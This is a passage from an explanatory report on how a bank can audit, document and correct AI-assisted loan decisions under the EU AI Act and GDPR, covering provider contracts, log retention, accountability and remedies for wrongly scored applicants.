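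With black-box access, the bank can still check counterfactuals, run swap tests and compare approvals by group, but it cannot inspect the computation behind a score or the provider's training data.

A contract can close much of the gap if the bank negotiates it before buying. It should oblige the provider to:

- keep every version that has made decisions, so that the bank can rerun old cases
- announce changes before they take effect
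- allow enough queries for explanations and group comparisons
- supply test results together with the data and settings behind them
- answer questions from regulators and courts, under confidentiality where necessary

A provider might refuse to keep old versions of a large language model available, because storing and running them is expensive. The bank could instead save each file, instruction and summary at the time of the decision. These records would show what the officer read, but without the old version the bank could no longer test which part of the file had led to an applicant being described as high-risk in the summary.

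Authorities may also have to go through several organisations to get evidence. Under the amended Article 77, bodies that enforce equality law can request documents from the market surveillance authority, which supervises AI systems under the Act. That authority must obtain them from the provider or deployer if necessary. But FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports that only a limited number of countries, including Ireland and Italy, had notified the Commission of their main contact authority by the summer of 2026. Equality bodies in the other countries might not know whom to ask.

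### Records, responsibility and remedies

An explanation can reveal a mistake in a loan decision, but the applicant also needs somebody who can correct it. If she proves that the missed payments on her file belong to another person, the bank has to correct the record, find the version of the model that scored her and run that version again on the corrected record. If the model then approves her, somebody needs the authority to grant the loan.

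The first step depends on records, so the bank should keep the input data, the model's version and output, the cutoff, the explanation it sent, and any reasons the officer gave. The AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months. That may be too short for a loan dispute, so the bank should keep its records for as long as the applicant can bring a claim, subject to data protection rules.

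Responsibility has to extend beyond the officer who signed the letter to the people who approved the model, chose the 8% cutoff and decided what to do about known weaknesses, and the bank should name them. The AI Act will also require deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and an officer has little authority if they can see that a recommendation is wrong but need three managers' permission to reject it.

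In most cases, the GDPR also gives people who face an automated decision at least the right to ask for a person to intervene, give their own view and contest the result. The reviewer should be able to order a correction, a new decision or, where the law provides for it, compensation. The bank should also find out whether the mistake affected anyone else. If a faulty data feed attached the wrong payment record to one applicant, the bank can search its logs for other applicants whose records came through the same feed and reconsider their applications without waiting for them to complain.
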